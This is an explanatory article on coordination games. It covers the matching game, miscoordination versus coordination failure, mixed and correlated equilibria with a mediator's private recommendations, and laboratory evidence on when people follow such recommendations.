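# Two-Player Project Choice: Miscoordination, Correlated Private Signals and Outside Options

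## The matching game and two ways it goes wrong

In a matching game, two players each choose a project at the same time and earn something only if their choices fit together. Matching games are coordination games, which game theorists use to model technical standards, bank runs and which side of the road people drive on. Even players who want exactly the same outcome may fail to reach it.

Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, must each commit the coming month to project A or project B without communicating first. Each project needs both of them. If both choose A, each gains v, where v is at least 1. If both choose B, each gains 1. If they choose different projects, both gain 0.

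| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana chooses A** | v, v | 0, 0 |
| **Ana chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell lists Ana's payoff first and Ben's second. The payoffs are utilities, which measure how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another, so multiplying them all by ten would not change the problem. The two payoffs in every cell are equal, which game theorists call common payoffs, so Ana and Ben have no conflict of interest.

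When v is 2, the table is the Hi-Lo game, which Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, illustrate with a rescue. Two neighbours enter a burning building at different points. Two children are trapped in one room and a third child in another. Each neighbour has time to reach only one room, and the rescue succeeds only if both go to the same one.

### Two equilibria and no rule for choosing

A player's best reply is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Ben chooses A, Ana gets v from A and nothing from B, so her best reply is A. If Ben chooses B, her best reply is B. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing only their own. Both matched outcomes are Nash equilibria, and neither split is. The match on B is an equilibrium however large v is. Even if v were 1,000, Ana would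 lose by switching to A alone, because her payoff would fall from 1 to 0.

Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, gives the classic argument for expecting players to reach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that a theory of rational play recommends one strategy to each player, and that both players know the theory. If the recommended pair were not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would have a reason to deviate, so the players would not both follow the theory. But the argument assumes a single recommendation, and in the matching game two pairs of strategies meet this condition equally well.

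The obvious answer is that Ana and Ben should choose A because it is better for both. Colman and Gold show how hard it is to derive this from the usual assumptions, which are that each player does what they judge best and knows that the other does too. Ana has a reason to choose A only if she has a reason to expect Ben to choose it. The same is true of Ben, so the reasoning is circular and gives neither of them a reason to choose A.

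If Ana assumes Ben is equally likely to choose A or B, she expects v/2 from A and 1/2 from B, so she chooses A. This argument fails if the players credit each other with unlimited powers of reasoning, because Ben could then reproduce it, predict that Ana will choose A, and choose A with certainty, which contradicts her assumption. A player who stops after one step of reasoning will choose A, and will be right if the other player does the same.

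Colman and Gold cite experiments in which virtually all players of the Hi-Lo game chose the better option. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dealt with the gap between the derivation and this behaviour by adding an axiom that rational players choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone, if there is one. They admitted that the axiom explained nothing, and Harsanyi dropped it a few years later. The handbook chapter *Epistemic game theory* concludes more generally that equilibrium behaviour "cannot arise out of strategic reasoning alone". Something else has to give each player correct beliefs about the other.

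### Miscoordination and coordination failure

Without such beliefs, Ana and Ben can go wrong in two ways. Kets, Kager and Sandroni (2022) study the same payoff table in *The Value of a Coordination Game* and name both. Miscoordination means that their choices don't match, for example when Ana spends the month on A while Ben spends it on B. Coordination failure means that their choices match, but on an outcome worse for both than another they could have matched on. If v is 2 and both work on B, each gets half of what they would have got by both working on A.

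The difference matters because only miscoordination gives a player reason to regret her own choice. After a split, Ana wishes she had chosen the other project. After a match on B she does not, since switching alone would have left her with nothing. Tyran's encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure* gives the example of two workers whose pay depends on their joint output. If both put in little effort, neither can gain by working harder alone, so both must change to do better. When v is 1, the two matches are equally good, so miscoordination is possible but coordination failure is not. Drivers who meet on a narrow road are an example.

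Devetag and Ortmann note in *When and Why?* (2006) that economists have used "coordination failure" for both problems. The best-known laboratory case is a coordination failure in the narrow sense. In 1990 Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil asked groups of 14 to 16 people to choose a number from 1 to 7, and paid each person according to their own number and the smallest number in the group. If everyone chose 7, each earned 1.30; if everyone chose 1, each earned 0.70. A person who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 0.10. All seven unanimous outcomes are equilibria, and the groups quickly moved to the worst one. Pairs who kept the same partner across rounds reached the best one. After reviewing the experiments that followed, Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

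A subsidy meant to fix coordination failure can cause miscoordination. Kets and colleagues model two players who would both gain if both invested, but who start at the equilibrium where neither does. A government then pays a subsidy to anyone who invests. The subsidy costs the players nothing, lowers no payoff, and increases investment. But if it is large enough to persuade some players and too small to persuade all, some invest alone. The players are worse off than before when a mismatch causes large losses and the subsidy is modest.

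### The mixed equilibrium

The matching game has a third Nash equilibrium, in which both failures occur with positive probability. Suppose that Ben chooses A with probability p. Ana then expects pv from choosing A and 1 − p from choosing B. The two are equal when

pv = 1 − p, that is, p = 1/(1 + v).

At this value of p, Ana is indifferent, so any strategy is a best reply, including choosing A with probability 1/(1 + v) herself. If she does, Ben is indifferent too, and neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. This is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, independently, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent.

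The players match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and each expects a payoff of v/(1 + v). When v is 1, each chooses A half the time, they match half the time and they earn 1/2 on average. When v is 2, each chooses the better project only a third of the time. They meet on A with probability 1/9 and on B with probability 4/9, so they match 5/9 of the time, and they earn 2 × 1/9 + 1 × 4/9 = 2/3. Larger values of v continue the pattern:

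| v | Each chooses A | Both on A | Both on B | Mismatch | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 44% | 44% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 20% | 4% | 64% | 32% | 0.80 |
| 9 | 10% | 1% | 81% | 18% | 0.90 |

The expected payoff v/(1 + v) is below 1 for every v, so two people who randomise in this way do worse than two who always choose the inferior project. As v rises, they mismatch less often, but only because they both choose B more often.

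The standard objection to the mixed equilibrium is that an improvement in project A makes people choose it less, when it should make them choose it more. This happens because Ben's probability of choosing A depends on what keeps Ana indifferent, not on Ben's own preferences. If A becomes more valuable, Ana stays indifferent only if Ben is less likely to choose it. Kets and colleagues count this against the mixed equilibrium. Under the solution concept they use instead, players choose an action more often when its payoff rises, and for v large enough both choose A for certain. Another objection is that an indifferent Ana has no reason to choose A with probability one third, since any other probability would serve her equally well.

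Both complaints assume that the players choose at random. Van Damme notes that a mixed strategy can also be read as one player's estimate of what the other will do. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, build on that reading. In their account, each player picks a definite action, and the mixture describes the other player's uncertainty about that choice. On this view, one third is the probability Ana assigns to Ben choosing A. It falls as v rises because, when A is worth more, a smaller chance of Ben choosing it is enough to make the two projects equally attractive to her. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, likewise holds that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan and the considerations that support it.

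Aumann and Brandenburger also prove that, with two players, such beliefs must form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, each knows the other is rational, and each knows what the other believes. For example, in the matching game with v equal to 2, suppose Ana thinks Ben might choose either project. Since she knows he is rational, both projects must be best replies to his belief about her, which is true only if he gives probability one third to her choosing A. By the same reasoning, Ana must give probability one third to Ben choosing A.

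The reply answers the objection, but it assumes that players know each other's beliefs, which is a demanding condition. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, but they warn against making too much of it. The reply also changes the meaning of the arithmetic. Ana and Ben each still expect a payoff of 2/3, but neither expects to match with probability 5/9. Ana knows her own choice, so she puts the chance of a match at 1/3 if she has chosen A and at 2/3 if she has chosen B. The 5/9 is also no longer a prediction of how often a large number of such pairs would match, because indifferent players might all happen to choose A.

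### How sure a player has to be

Ana should choose A if she thinks Ben will choose A with a probability above 1/(1 + v), and B if she thinks the probability is lower. This threshold applies even when neither player is indifferent. It is one half when v is 1, one third when v is 2 and one tenth when v is 9.

Harsanyi and Selten's notion of risk dominance follows from this threshold. Van Damme derives it from what a player loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium. Ana loses v if she leaves the match on A and 1 if she leaves the match on B, so the confidence she needs for A is 1/(1 + v), the second loss divided by the sum of the two. In a symmetric game, the equilibrium that requires confidence below 1/2 risk-dominates the other. The match on A therefore risk-dominates the match on B when v is above 1, and neither dominates when v equals 1. So in the matching game the more rewarding equilibrium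 is also the less risky one.

The two can differ when a player has a safe option. Devetag and Ortmann describe a 1992 experiment in which Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross offered each player a choice between a certain 800 and a risky option that paid 1,000 if the partner took it too and 0 otherwise. The risky option pays more on average only if the player is more than 80 per cent confident that the partner will take it. Coordination failure was widespread among players who could not communicate and disappeared when both could send messages. The certain 800 works like an outside option because its payoff does not depend on what the other player does.

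Players do not always choose the equilibrium that both reward and risk favour. Keser and Vogt (2000), in *Why do experimental subjects choose an equilibrium*, report a two-by-two coordination game in which only half the subjects chose the strategy belonging to that equilibrium. The near-unanimity in the Hi-Lo experiments therefore does not extend to every game in which the two criteria agree.

### What each player knows

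A player's confidence in the other player can come from a private signal, which is information that only one player sees. The signal need not concern the projects. In *A Theory of Strategic Uncertainty and Cultural Diversity* (Kets and Sandroni, 2020), it is a player's first impulse to take one action or the other, which only that player observes and which changes nobody's payoff. A player's type is everything the player privately knows or believes when choosing, including beliefs about the other player. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

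Aumann and Brandenburger use the matching game with v equal to 2 to show how little of this a match requires. Ana and Ben both choose B, and each is certain that the other will. Both are rational, yet they are at the inferior equilibrium. Ana thinks there is an even chance that Ben is a different type, who also chooses B but thinks she is equally likely to choose A or B. That type of Ben is making a mistake, since he could expect 1 from A and only 1/2 from B. So Ana does not know that Ben knows her choice, or even that he is rational. For a match, it is enough that each knows what the other will do, but two colleagues who cannot talk do not know this.

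Private signals can supply part of that knowledge if they are correlated, meaning that each player's signal is evidence about what the other player saw. Kets and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Mehta and others in which players played the game with v equal to 1, but one of the two options had a label that stood out, as "heads" does beside "tails". Players earned 0.76 on average, compared with 0.50 in the mixed equilibrium. A player who felt drawn to "heads" had reason to think their partner did too, and players who can rely on such private cues may reach what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium.

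## Private signals that say nothing about the projects

A signal can help Ana and Ben match even if it contains no information about either project. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, give the example of a traffic light at a crossroads where two cars meet at night. The light's colour doesn't change the road or how much either driver wants to get home. But a driver who sees red has good reason to think the other sees green and will go, so stopping is the better choice.

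Robert Aumann set out the general idea in 1974 and developed it in 1987. Game theorists had normally assumed that players choose independently, but Aumann let them base their choices on correlated signals. In a correlated equilibrium, each player privately receives a recommendation drawn from a known joint distribution and wants to follow it if the other player follows theirs.

### Aumann's three cards

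Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, explain the idea with the game of Chicken, in which each of two players either dares or yields.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

In this game, each player wants to choose differently from the other and would rather be the one who dares. In each of the two pure Nash equilibria, one player dares and the other yields. In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares with probability 2/5 and has an expected payoff of 5.4. If the players instead decide who dares by a coin toss they both see, each has an expected payoff of 6.

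Aumann's arrangement does better still. Someone draws one of three equally likely cards, marked X, Y and Z. Player 1 learns only whether the card is X, and dares if it is. Player 2 learns only whether the card is Z, and dares if it is. On card Y both yield, so each player's expected payoff is (9 + 7 + 3)/3, or about 6.33.

Neither player gains by departing from this plan. If Player 1 learns that the card is X, she knows that Player 2 will yield, and daring gives her 9 while yielding gives her 7. If she learns that it is not X, then Y and Z are equally likely, so Player 2 is equally likely to yield or to dare. Yielding then gives her 5 on average and daring gives her 4.5. The plan depends on her being unable to tell Y from Z. If she knew the card was Y, she would know that Player 2 would yield, and she would dare.

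Roger Myerson described such arrangements in terms of a mediator, a person or machine that draws an outcome from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player their own part in it. Signals can take other forms, but Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) explain in *Coordination via correlation* that, by Myerson's "revelation principle", whatever players can achieve in equilibrium with correlated signals of any kind, they can also achieve with a mediator's recommendations.

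### Obedience in the matching game

Suppose a third colleague, Carla, acts as a mediator for Ana and Ben. She draws a pair of recommendations at random and tells each of them only their own. Let P(AB) be the probability that she recommends A to Ana and B to Ben, and define P(AA), P(BA) and P(BB) similarly.

Suppose Ana hears A. If Ben obeys, he will choose A with probability P(AA)/(P(AA) + P(AB)), so Ana's expected payoff from choosing A is v times that. Her expected payoff from choosing B is P(AB)/(P(AA) + P(AB)). The denominators are the same, so obeying is at least as good as disobeying if v × P(AA) is at least P(AB). The other three cases work the same way.

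| Who hears what | Obeying is best if |
|---|---|
| Ana hears A | v × P(AA) ≥ P(AB) |
| Ana hears B | P(BB) ≥ v × P(BA) |
| Ben hears A | v × P(AA) ≥ P(BA) |
| Ben hears B | P(BB) ≥ v × P(AB) |

Any four probabilities that add up to 1 and satisfy these conditions form a correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a special case. If Carla always recommends A to both players, P(AA) is 1 and all four conditions hold. They also hold if she always recommends B to both. If she recommends A to each player independently with probability p, the first condition becomes vp ≥ 1 − p and the second becomes 1 − p ≥ vp. Both hold only if p = 1/(1 + v), which is the mixed equilibrium. The conditions are linear, so any average of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. For example, Carla can toss a coin to decide whether to recommend A to both players or B to both.

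The conditions assume that the other player obeys. When they hold, obedience is an equilibrium, but there are others. If Ana expects Ben to ignore Carla, she has no reason to listen to Carla either. Duffy and Feltovich point out that each Nash equilibrium of the original game has a corresponding "babbling" equilibrium, in which the players ignore their recommendations and play that Nash equilibrium.

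### How closely the signals must agree

Now let Carla treat the two projects alike. Each player hears A or B with equal chance, and the two recommendations agree with probability q. Then P(AA) and P(BB) are both q/2, and P(AB) and P(BA) are both (1 − q)/2. A player who hears A should obey if vq ≥ 1 − q, which means that q is at least 1/(1 + v). A player who hears B should obey if q ≥ v(1 − q), which means that

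q ≥ v/(1 + v).

Since v is at least 1, the condition for B is harder to meet. A player who hears B will give up a chance at the better project only if fairly sure that the other player heard B too. Obeying every recommendation is therefore an equilibrium only if q is at least v/(1 + v), which is 1/2 when v is 1 and 2/3 when v is 2.

With v = 1 and q = 0.8, if Ana hears A, she concludes that Ben heard A with probability 0.8. Her expected payoff is 0.8 if she obeys and 0.2 if she disobeys. If both obey, they match 80 per cent of the time and get 0.8 each on average, compared with 0.5 if they choose independently at random. With v = 2 and the same q, obeying a recommendation of B gives 0.8 on average and disobeying gives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so they still obey, and they get 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 each on average. With v = 5, disobeying a recommendation of B would give 1, so obedience breaks down even though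 the signals are as reliable as before.

The average payoff from obedience is q(1 + v)/2. At the lowest workable q this comes to v/2.

| v | Smallest q for obedience | Average payoff at that q | Average payoff if q is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 4.5 | 5.0 |

When v is above 1, even the least reliable signals that players would follow give them a higher payoff than the mixed equilibrium, where the payoff is always below 1. Both players would do better still by always choosing A, so the signals are useful to players who cannot count on each other to do that.

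Carla can do better by recommending A more often. With v equal to 2, suppose she sends both players to A with probability 0.6, both to B with probability 0.2, and splits them in each direction with probability 0.1. They match 80 per cent of the time, the same as when q is 0.8, but earn 1.4 on average instead of 1.2. When a player hears B, the probability that the other also heard B is 0.2/0.3, or 2/3, which is just enough to make B worth choosing.

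Signals that usually disagree can also be useful. If v is 1 and q is 0.2, the players would mismatch four times out of five if both obeyed their signals. But if Ana obeys and Ben does the opposite of what he hears, they match four times out of five, and neither gains by changing. The signals help because each is evidence about the other, and because each player knows how the other will act on what they hear.

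### Public, partly correlated and independent signals

Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, call a device public if each player can tell from their own recommendation what the other player heard. In the matching game, the device is public when q is 1. A coin toss that both players see has the same effect. Obeying a public recommendation to match is an equilibrium however large v is, because each player is sure which project the other will choose and gets nothing by choosing differently.

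Signals are partly correlated when q is between 1/2 and 1. Ana's signal then makes it more likely, but not certain, that Ben saw the same thing. The signals are independent if hers doesn't change the odds of his, which means that q is 1/2 when A and B are equally likely. Obeying these independent signals is an equilibrium only if v is 1, and even then the players are indifferent and do no better than in the mixed equilibrium. If v is 2, a player who hears B prefers to choose A, because the other player is equally likely to have heard A or B.

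In Chicken, hiding part of the card from each player raised both their payoffs. In the matching game, if the recommendations treat the projects alike, payoffs rise steadily with q, so a public signal is better than any private one. Private signals still matter because people who cannot talk often have nothing better, for example when each has only a first impulse.

### Knowing how the signals are related

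Ana has to know q to decide whether to obey. Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players who start from the same probabilities will reach a correlated equilibrium. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that this argument depends mostly on the shared starting probabilities, which are hard to justify. A mediator who publicly announces the distribution meets this objection, which is one reason experimenters like the arrangement.

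If a player misjudges the correlation, the players can fail to benefit from strongly correlated signals. Let v be 2 and q be 0.9. If Ana and Ben both know this and obey, each earns 1.35 on average. But suppose Ana thinks the signals are independent. When she hears B, she thinks there is only an even chance that Ben heard B too, so she chooses A whatever she hears. If Ben obeys, they match half the time and each earns 1 on average.

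Giordano (2026), in *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities*, studies players who learn only some facts about how the signals are related. In the main version, they fill in the rest with the maximum-entropy distribution, the most evenly spread one that fits those facts. If they know only how often each signal occurs, they treat the signals as independent, an error called correlation neglect. They then choose what is best given that belief, but the true process determines what happens.

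In one of Giordano's examples, two divisions choose a technical standard, and each receives a recommendation from a consultant. The consultants use overlapping data, and their recommendations are always opposite, but the divisions know only how often each recommendation comes up. These frequencies match the mixed equilibrium, so a division that assumes the recommendations are independent is willing to follow its own. The two divisions therefore mismatch every time. The matching game with v equal to 1 gives the same result. Ana hears A half the time, believes that Ben is equally likely to have heard either project, and is willing to obey. If she knew the true process, she would do the opposite of what she heard. No correlated equilibrium with a fully known distribution always splits the players, because each would know which project the other was about to choose and would switch to it.

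Telling players only part of the signal distribution can also help them. In another of Giordano's examples, two firms decide whether to expand in a market with room for one expansion. An analyst always tells both to stay small, but the firms know only that the analyst never tells both to expand. They treat the three remaining pairs of recommendations as equally likely, so a firm told to stay small does best by staying small. Each firm earns 5, more than the 14/3 it would get in the best correlated equilibrium.

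Giordano's main theorem describes everything that a designer can bring about in this way. If the payoffs are rational numbers, the designer can produce any mixture of outcomes that each have positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. The matching game's mixed equilibrium gives positive probability to all four outcomes, so a designer who controls what Ana and Ben learn could produce any pattern, from always matching on A to always mismatching. The designer only has to tell them which pairs of messages never occur.

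The theorem holds for a wide class of rules for filling in the missing facts, though the example of the technical standard relies on maximum entropy. A more serious limit is that the players form their beliefs only once, before they receive any message. Giordano leaves open what happens when they can learn from past play. Two divisions that had mismatched ten times in a row would presumably begin to doubt that their consultants' advice was independent.

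### Whether people follow recommendations

Experimenters usually remove this kind of uncertainty by announcing the joint distribution of the signals to everyone. Several have used the game of Chicken, where a correlated equilibrium can give both players a higher expected payoff than any average of Nash equilibria that gives them equal payoffs.

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, used a version of the game in which each player chose to dare or yield. If one dared and the other yielded, the darer earned 48 and the yielder earned 9. Two yielders earned 39 each and two darers earned 3 each. The recommendations told one player to dare and the other to yield 75 per cent of the time, with each player equally likely to be the one told to dare, and told both to yield the other 25 per cent. Players who always obeyed would have earned 31.1 on average, against 20.4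 in the mixed equilibrium and 28.5 from a public coin toss. In the main treatment, people followed about 80 per cent of their recommendations and earned well above 20.4 but less than 31.1.

Obedience paid well in that game, so people may have followed the recommendations because they understood the equilibrium, were drawn to the high payoffs or wanted to please the experimenter. Duffy and Feltovich tried to separate these explanations with four sets of recommendations for the game of Chicken in the table above. The "good" set was Aumann's three cards, and the "Nash" set was a coin toss between the two pure equilibria. The "bad" set, which told both players to dare in 20 per cent of cases, met the obedience conditions but paid less than any Nash equilibrium that gives the players equal payoffs. The "very good" set, which told both to yield in 80 per cent of cases, offered the highest payoffs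 but was not an equilibrium, since a player who is told to yield and expects the other to obey does better by daring.

In the experiment, 192 students played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing partners. They knew the distribution, and a quiz made sure they understood that they could disobey. The fourth column of the table gives the follow rate expected by chance if players ignored the recommendations and played the mixed equilibrium.

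| Recommendations | Payoff if both obey | Followed | By chance | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |
| None | – | – | – | 5.39 |

People followed the good and the Nash recommendations clearly more often than chance, but when given very good ones they behaved much as if they had received none. This is evidence against blind obedience, a wish to please the experimenter and a simple attraction to high payoffs. The result for the bad recommendations shows that meeting the obedience conditions is not enough in practice to make people follow a recommendation. Each player had a reason to follow them if the other did, but so many players did not that following them no longer gave the higher payoff.

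Earnings did not differ significantly between the four sets of recommendations, and earnings under the good set were close to those with no recommendations. At a follow rate of 73 per cent, both members of a pair followed their recommendations only about half the time. Subjects were somewhat more likely to follow a recommendation if following had worked for them before, though past success explained little of their behaviour.

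### Signals without an obvious meaning

The effect was much larger in the experiment by Duffy, Lai and Lim, whose game was closer to Ana and Ben's. The game was a Battle of the Sexes, in which two players earn something only if they choose the same action, but they prefer to match on different actions. A match on X paid 9 to one player and 3 to the other, and a match on Y reversed these amounts. Before each of 60 rounds, a computer showed both players the same announcement, and both knew it was the same. Some groups saw the name of an action, X or Y. Others saw @ or #, which had no connection with the actions. A control group saw nothing.

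The two kinds of announcement did not work equally well among subjects whose partners changed from round to round, although the revelation principle implies that they should.

| Announcement | Matched | Matched in the last 10 rounds | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of an action | 91% | 99% | 5.47 |
| Meaningless symbol | 58% | 67% | 3.48 |
| None | 55% | 60% | 3.29 |

Players who saw a symbol had a new coordination problem, since they had to agree on which symbol stood for which action. Four of the nine groups never agreed. Among the groups that did, some matched the at sign with X and others with Y. Signals that named an action solved this problem immediately, and every group with changing partners that saw names took them literally.

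Subjects who kept the same partner throughout matched 87 per cent of the time without announcements, mostly by taking turns at getting their preferred outcome. Announcements of either kind made no significant difference to these subjects, and some pairs ignored the announcements and took turns anyway. The pairs could condition their choices on their shared history, as they would on a correlated signal. Ana and Ben choose only once, so they cannot take turns.

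### Why people disobey

People may disobey a sound recommendation because they doubt that the other player will obey, dislike the outcome it leads to, or prefer one of the two actions. Two experiments measure how often people follow recommendations as the payoffs vary, and their results fit the first explanation better than one might expect from their designs.

Bone and colleagues compared a public coin toss between the pure equilibria of Chicken with a private device like Aumann's three cards. They chose the payoffs so that obeying either device paid 14 on average. Two yielders earned 14 each, two darers earned 2 each, and a darer earned 17 against a yielder, who earned 11. If the other player was sure to obey, the gain from obeying the private device was 3 for either recommendation, and the gain from obeying the public device was 3 for "dare" and 9 for "yield". The 96 subjects played 20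 rounds each.

Subjects followed 78 per cent of public recommendations and 72 per cent of private ones, a difference that was not significant. Under both devices they followed "yield" more often than "dare", even though the theoretical gains from following each were equal under the private device. Bone and colleagues suggest that yielding may look like a dominant strategy, because it loses little when the other player yields and gains a great deal when the other player dares. The gains from following recommendations are different when calculated from how often the other players actually followed theirs.

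| Recommendation | Gain if the other surely obeys | Gain at the actual follow rates | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, "yield" | 9 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Private, "yield" | 3 | 2.4 | 75% |
| Public, "dare" | 3 | 1.5 | 69% |
| Private, "dare" | 3 | 0.05 | 65% |

The follow rates rank in the same order as the actual gains. Daring is worthwhile only if the other player yields at least three quarters of the time, and under the private device those who heard "yield" did so 75 per cent of the time. A subject with accurate expectations therefore had almost nothing to gain from obeying "dare". An earlier paper by Bone, Drouvelis and Ray, *Coordination in 2 x 2 Games by Following Recommendations from Correlated Equilibria*, compared treatments in Chicken and two versions of the Battle of the Sexes. There too, follow rates varied significantly among treatments with equal expected payoffs.

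Anbarcı and colleagues examined fairness in games where two players earned something only if they chose different actions, and one action always paid more than the other. A computer recommended the better-paid action to one player, chosen at random, and the other action to the second player. Both players therefore had the same chance of being favoured, although following the recommendations gave them unequal earnings. In the most unequal game, the favoured player earned 13 and the other earned 1. Each of the 288 subjects played one of six such games.

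Subjects followed favourable recommendations about 90 per cent of the time in every game, but their response to unfavourable ones depended heavily on the payoffs. Anbarcı and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of earning less than the other player. Someone who dislikes it enough would rather both players got nothing than accept 1 while the other gets 13. The temptation to ignore the recommendation grows as the gap widens or the smaller payoff shrinks.

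Doubt about the other player would produce the same ranking of the games. Call the larger payoff M and the smaller one n. A player who hears the unfavourable recommendation gets n by obeying if the other obeys, and M by disobeying if the other disobeys. Obeying is better only if the other player obeys with probability at least M/(M + n), which is the earlier threshold v/(1 + v) with v replaced by M/n.

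| Payoffs (M and n) | Confidence needed to obey | Unfavourable recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 59% | 84% |
| 13 and 7 | 65% | 79% |
| 10 and 4 | 71% | 67% |
| 7 and 1 | 88% | 58% |
| 10 and 1 | 91% | 47% |
| 13 and 1 | 93% | 41% |

In the game with payoffs of 13 and 1, favoured players obeyed 92 per cent of the time. The other player would have earned 0.92 on average by obeying and 1.08 by disobeying, so even someone who cared only about money had reason to disobey. Money does not explain all the disobedience, because with payoffs of 7 and 1 obeying earned more, and players still disobeyed 42 per cent of unfavourable recommendations. However, the fairness model also predicted that players would ask for recommendations less often in the more unequal games. When Anbarcı and colleagues let one member of each pair choose whether to receive recommendations, those players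 asked for them 78 per cent of the time, with no systematic difference between games.

To separate doubt about the other player from concern about that player's earnings, Cason and Sharma had some people play against robots that always followed their recommendations. Obedience rose enough to produce the correlated equilibrium. Playing against a robot also removes concern about another person's earnings, so they added a treatment in which a person received the robot's earnings. People obeyed there too. Cason and Sharma conclude that people had disobeyed when playing with humans because they were unsure what their partners expected and would do, not because they were concerned about their partners' earnings.

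A later experiment did not find this effect. Aldama, Draganoff and Pahwa (2025), in *An experiment in the role of identity in fostering coordination*, recruited 838 people online to make a single choice in a game like Chicken, with the actions labelled Hawk and Dove. Each participant played with a person who shared their taste in painting, a person who did not, a person about whom they knew nothing, or a computer that always followed its recommendation. About three quarters of the participants in every group followed their own recommendation.

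A quarter of the people facing that computer disobeyed, and doubt about the partner cannot explain this. They may have misunderstood the game, though they had to pass a quiz on it and the instructions stated that following was better if the partner followed. Their choices also did not closely track the money at stake. If the partner obeyed, a player gained 10 points by obeying "Hawk" and less than 1 by obeying "Dove", yet people followed "Dove" about 20 percentage points more often. Dove always paid at least 10 points and Hawk could pay nothing, so some participants may have chosen Dove whatever they heard, to avoid the worst outcome.

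In all these games, the two players could earn different amounts from the same outcome, which makes it hard to separate fairness from doubt as a motive for disobeying. Ana and Ben always earn the same amount as each other, so neither can envy the other. Of these two motives, only doubt could lead Ana to disobey Carla.

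## What common payoffs change

Players whose interests differ can use a shared signal to decide who gives way. The standard example is the battle of the sexes, which R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced in 1957. In Ana and Ben's version, Ana would rather match on A and Ben on B.

| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana chooses A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

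Both matches are Nash equilibria, and each favours a different player. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3. They match only 4/9 of the time, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than either would get by always matching on the other's favourite. If they instead toss a coin that both can see, and choose A after heads and B after tails, they always match and each expects 3/2. No arrangement can give both players more than 3/2, since the two payoffs in a match add up to 3.

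With v equal to 2, players in the matching game get 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium and 3/2 from a coin toss, the same as in the battle of the sexes. In the battle of the sexes, the toss prevents mismatches and gives each player an equal chance of the better payoff. In the matching game, both players get the better payoff when they choose A, so they would do better by always choosing A than by tossing a coin.

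No correlated equilibrium of the matching game can beat the match on A. If Carla draws the recommendations and both players obey, each expects v × P(AA) + P(BB). This is a weighted average of the payoffs in the table, so it cannot exceed the largest, v. Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs*, use the same reasoning to show that randomising never beats the best definite plan when payoffs are common. With common payoffs, the best outcome is always an equilibrium. Correlation raised payoffs in Chicken because the outcome in which both players yield is not an equilibrium there, and Aumann's cards let the players reach it a third of the time.

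### Why the best joint plan is an equilibrium

The proof comes from team theory, a branch of economics about groups whose members share a goal but may have different information. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit it to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner (1972). If Ana could gain by changing her part of the joint plan with the highest common payoff while Ben kept to his, the changed plan would have a higher common payoff than the best plan, which is impossible.

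The proof also covers plans in which each player's choice depends on private information. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, applies it to voters who want the same result but have seen different evidence. If three jurors each form the right view with probability 0.6, independently, and vote for it, the majority is right with probability 0.648. But a strategic juror may not vote as her own evidence suggests, because her vote matters only when the others are split, and a split can itself be evidence about the case. McLennan shows that the best joint plan is an equilibrium. Since sincere voting is one possible joint plan, strategic jurors have an equilibrium in which they do at least as well as sincere ones.

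Emmons and colleagues extend the argument to players who must all use the same strategy, such as machines running one program. In their example, two identical self-driving taxis choose between two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. If both run the same program and cannot communicate, their best strategy is to choose at random with equal odds, which earns 1.5 on average. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither taxi can improve on 1.5 by changing its strategy alone.

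Emmons and colleagues prove the general theorem that any shared strategy that beats all slightly different shared strategies is a Nash equilibrium. If one player could gain by switching to some action, all the players in the same position could move a little probability to that action. Each small shift would add to the common payoff, so the original strategy could not have been better than all its neighbours.

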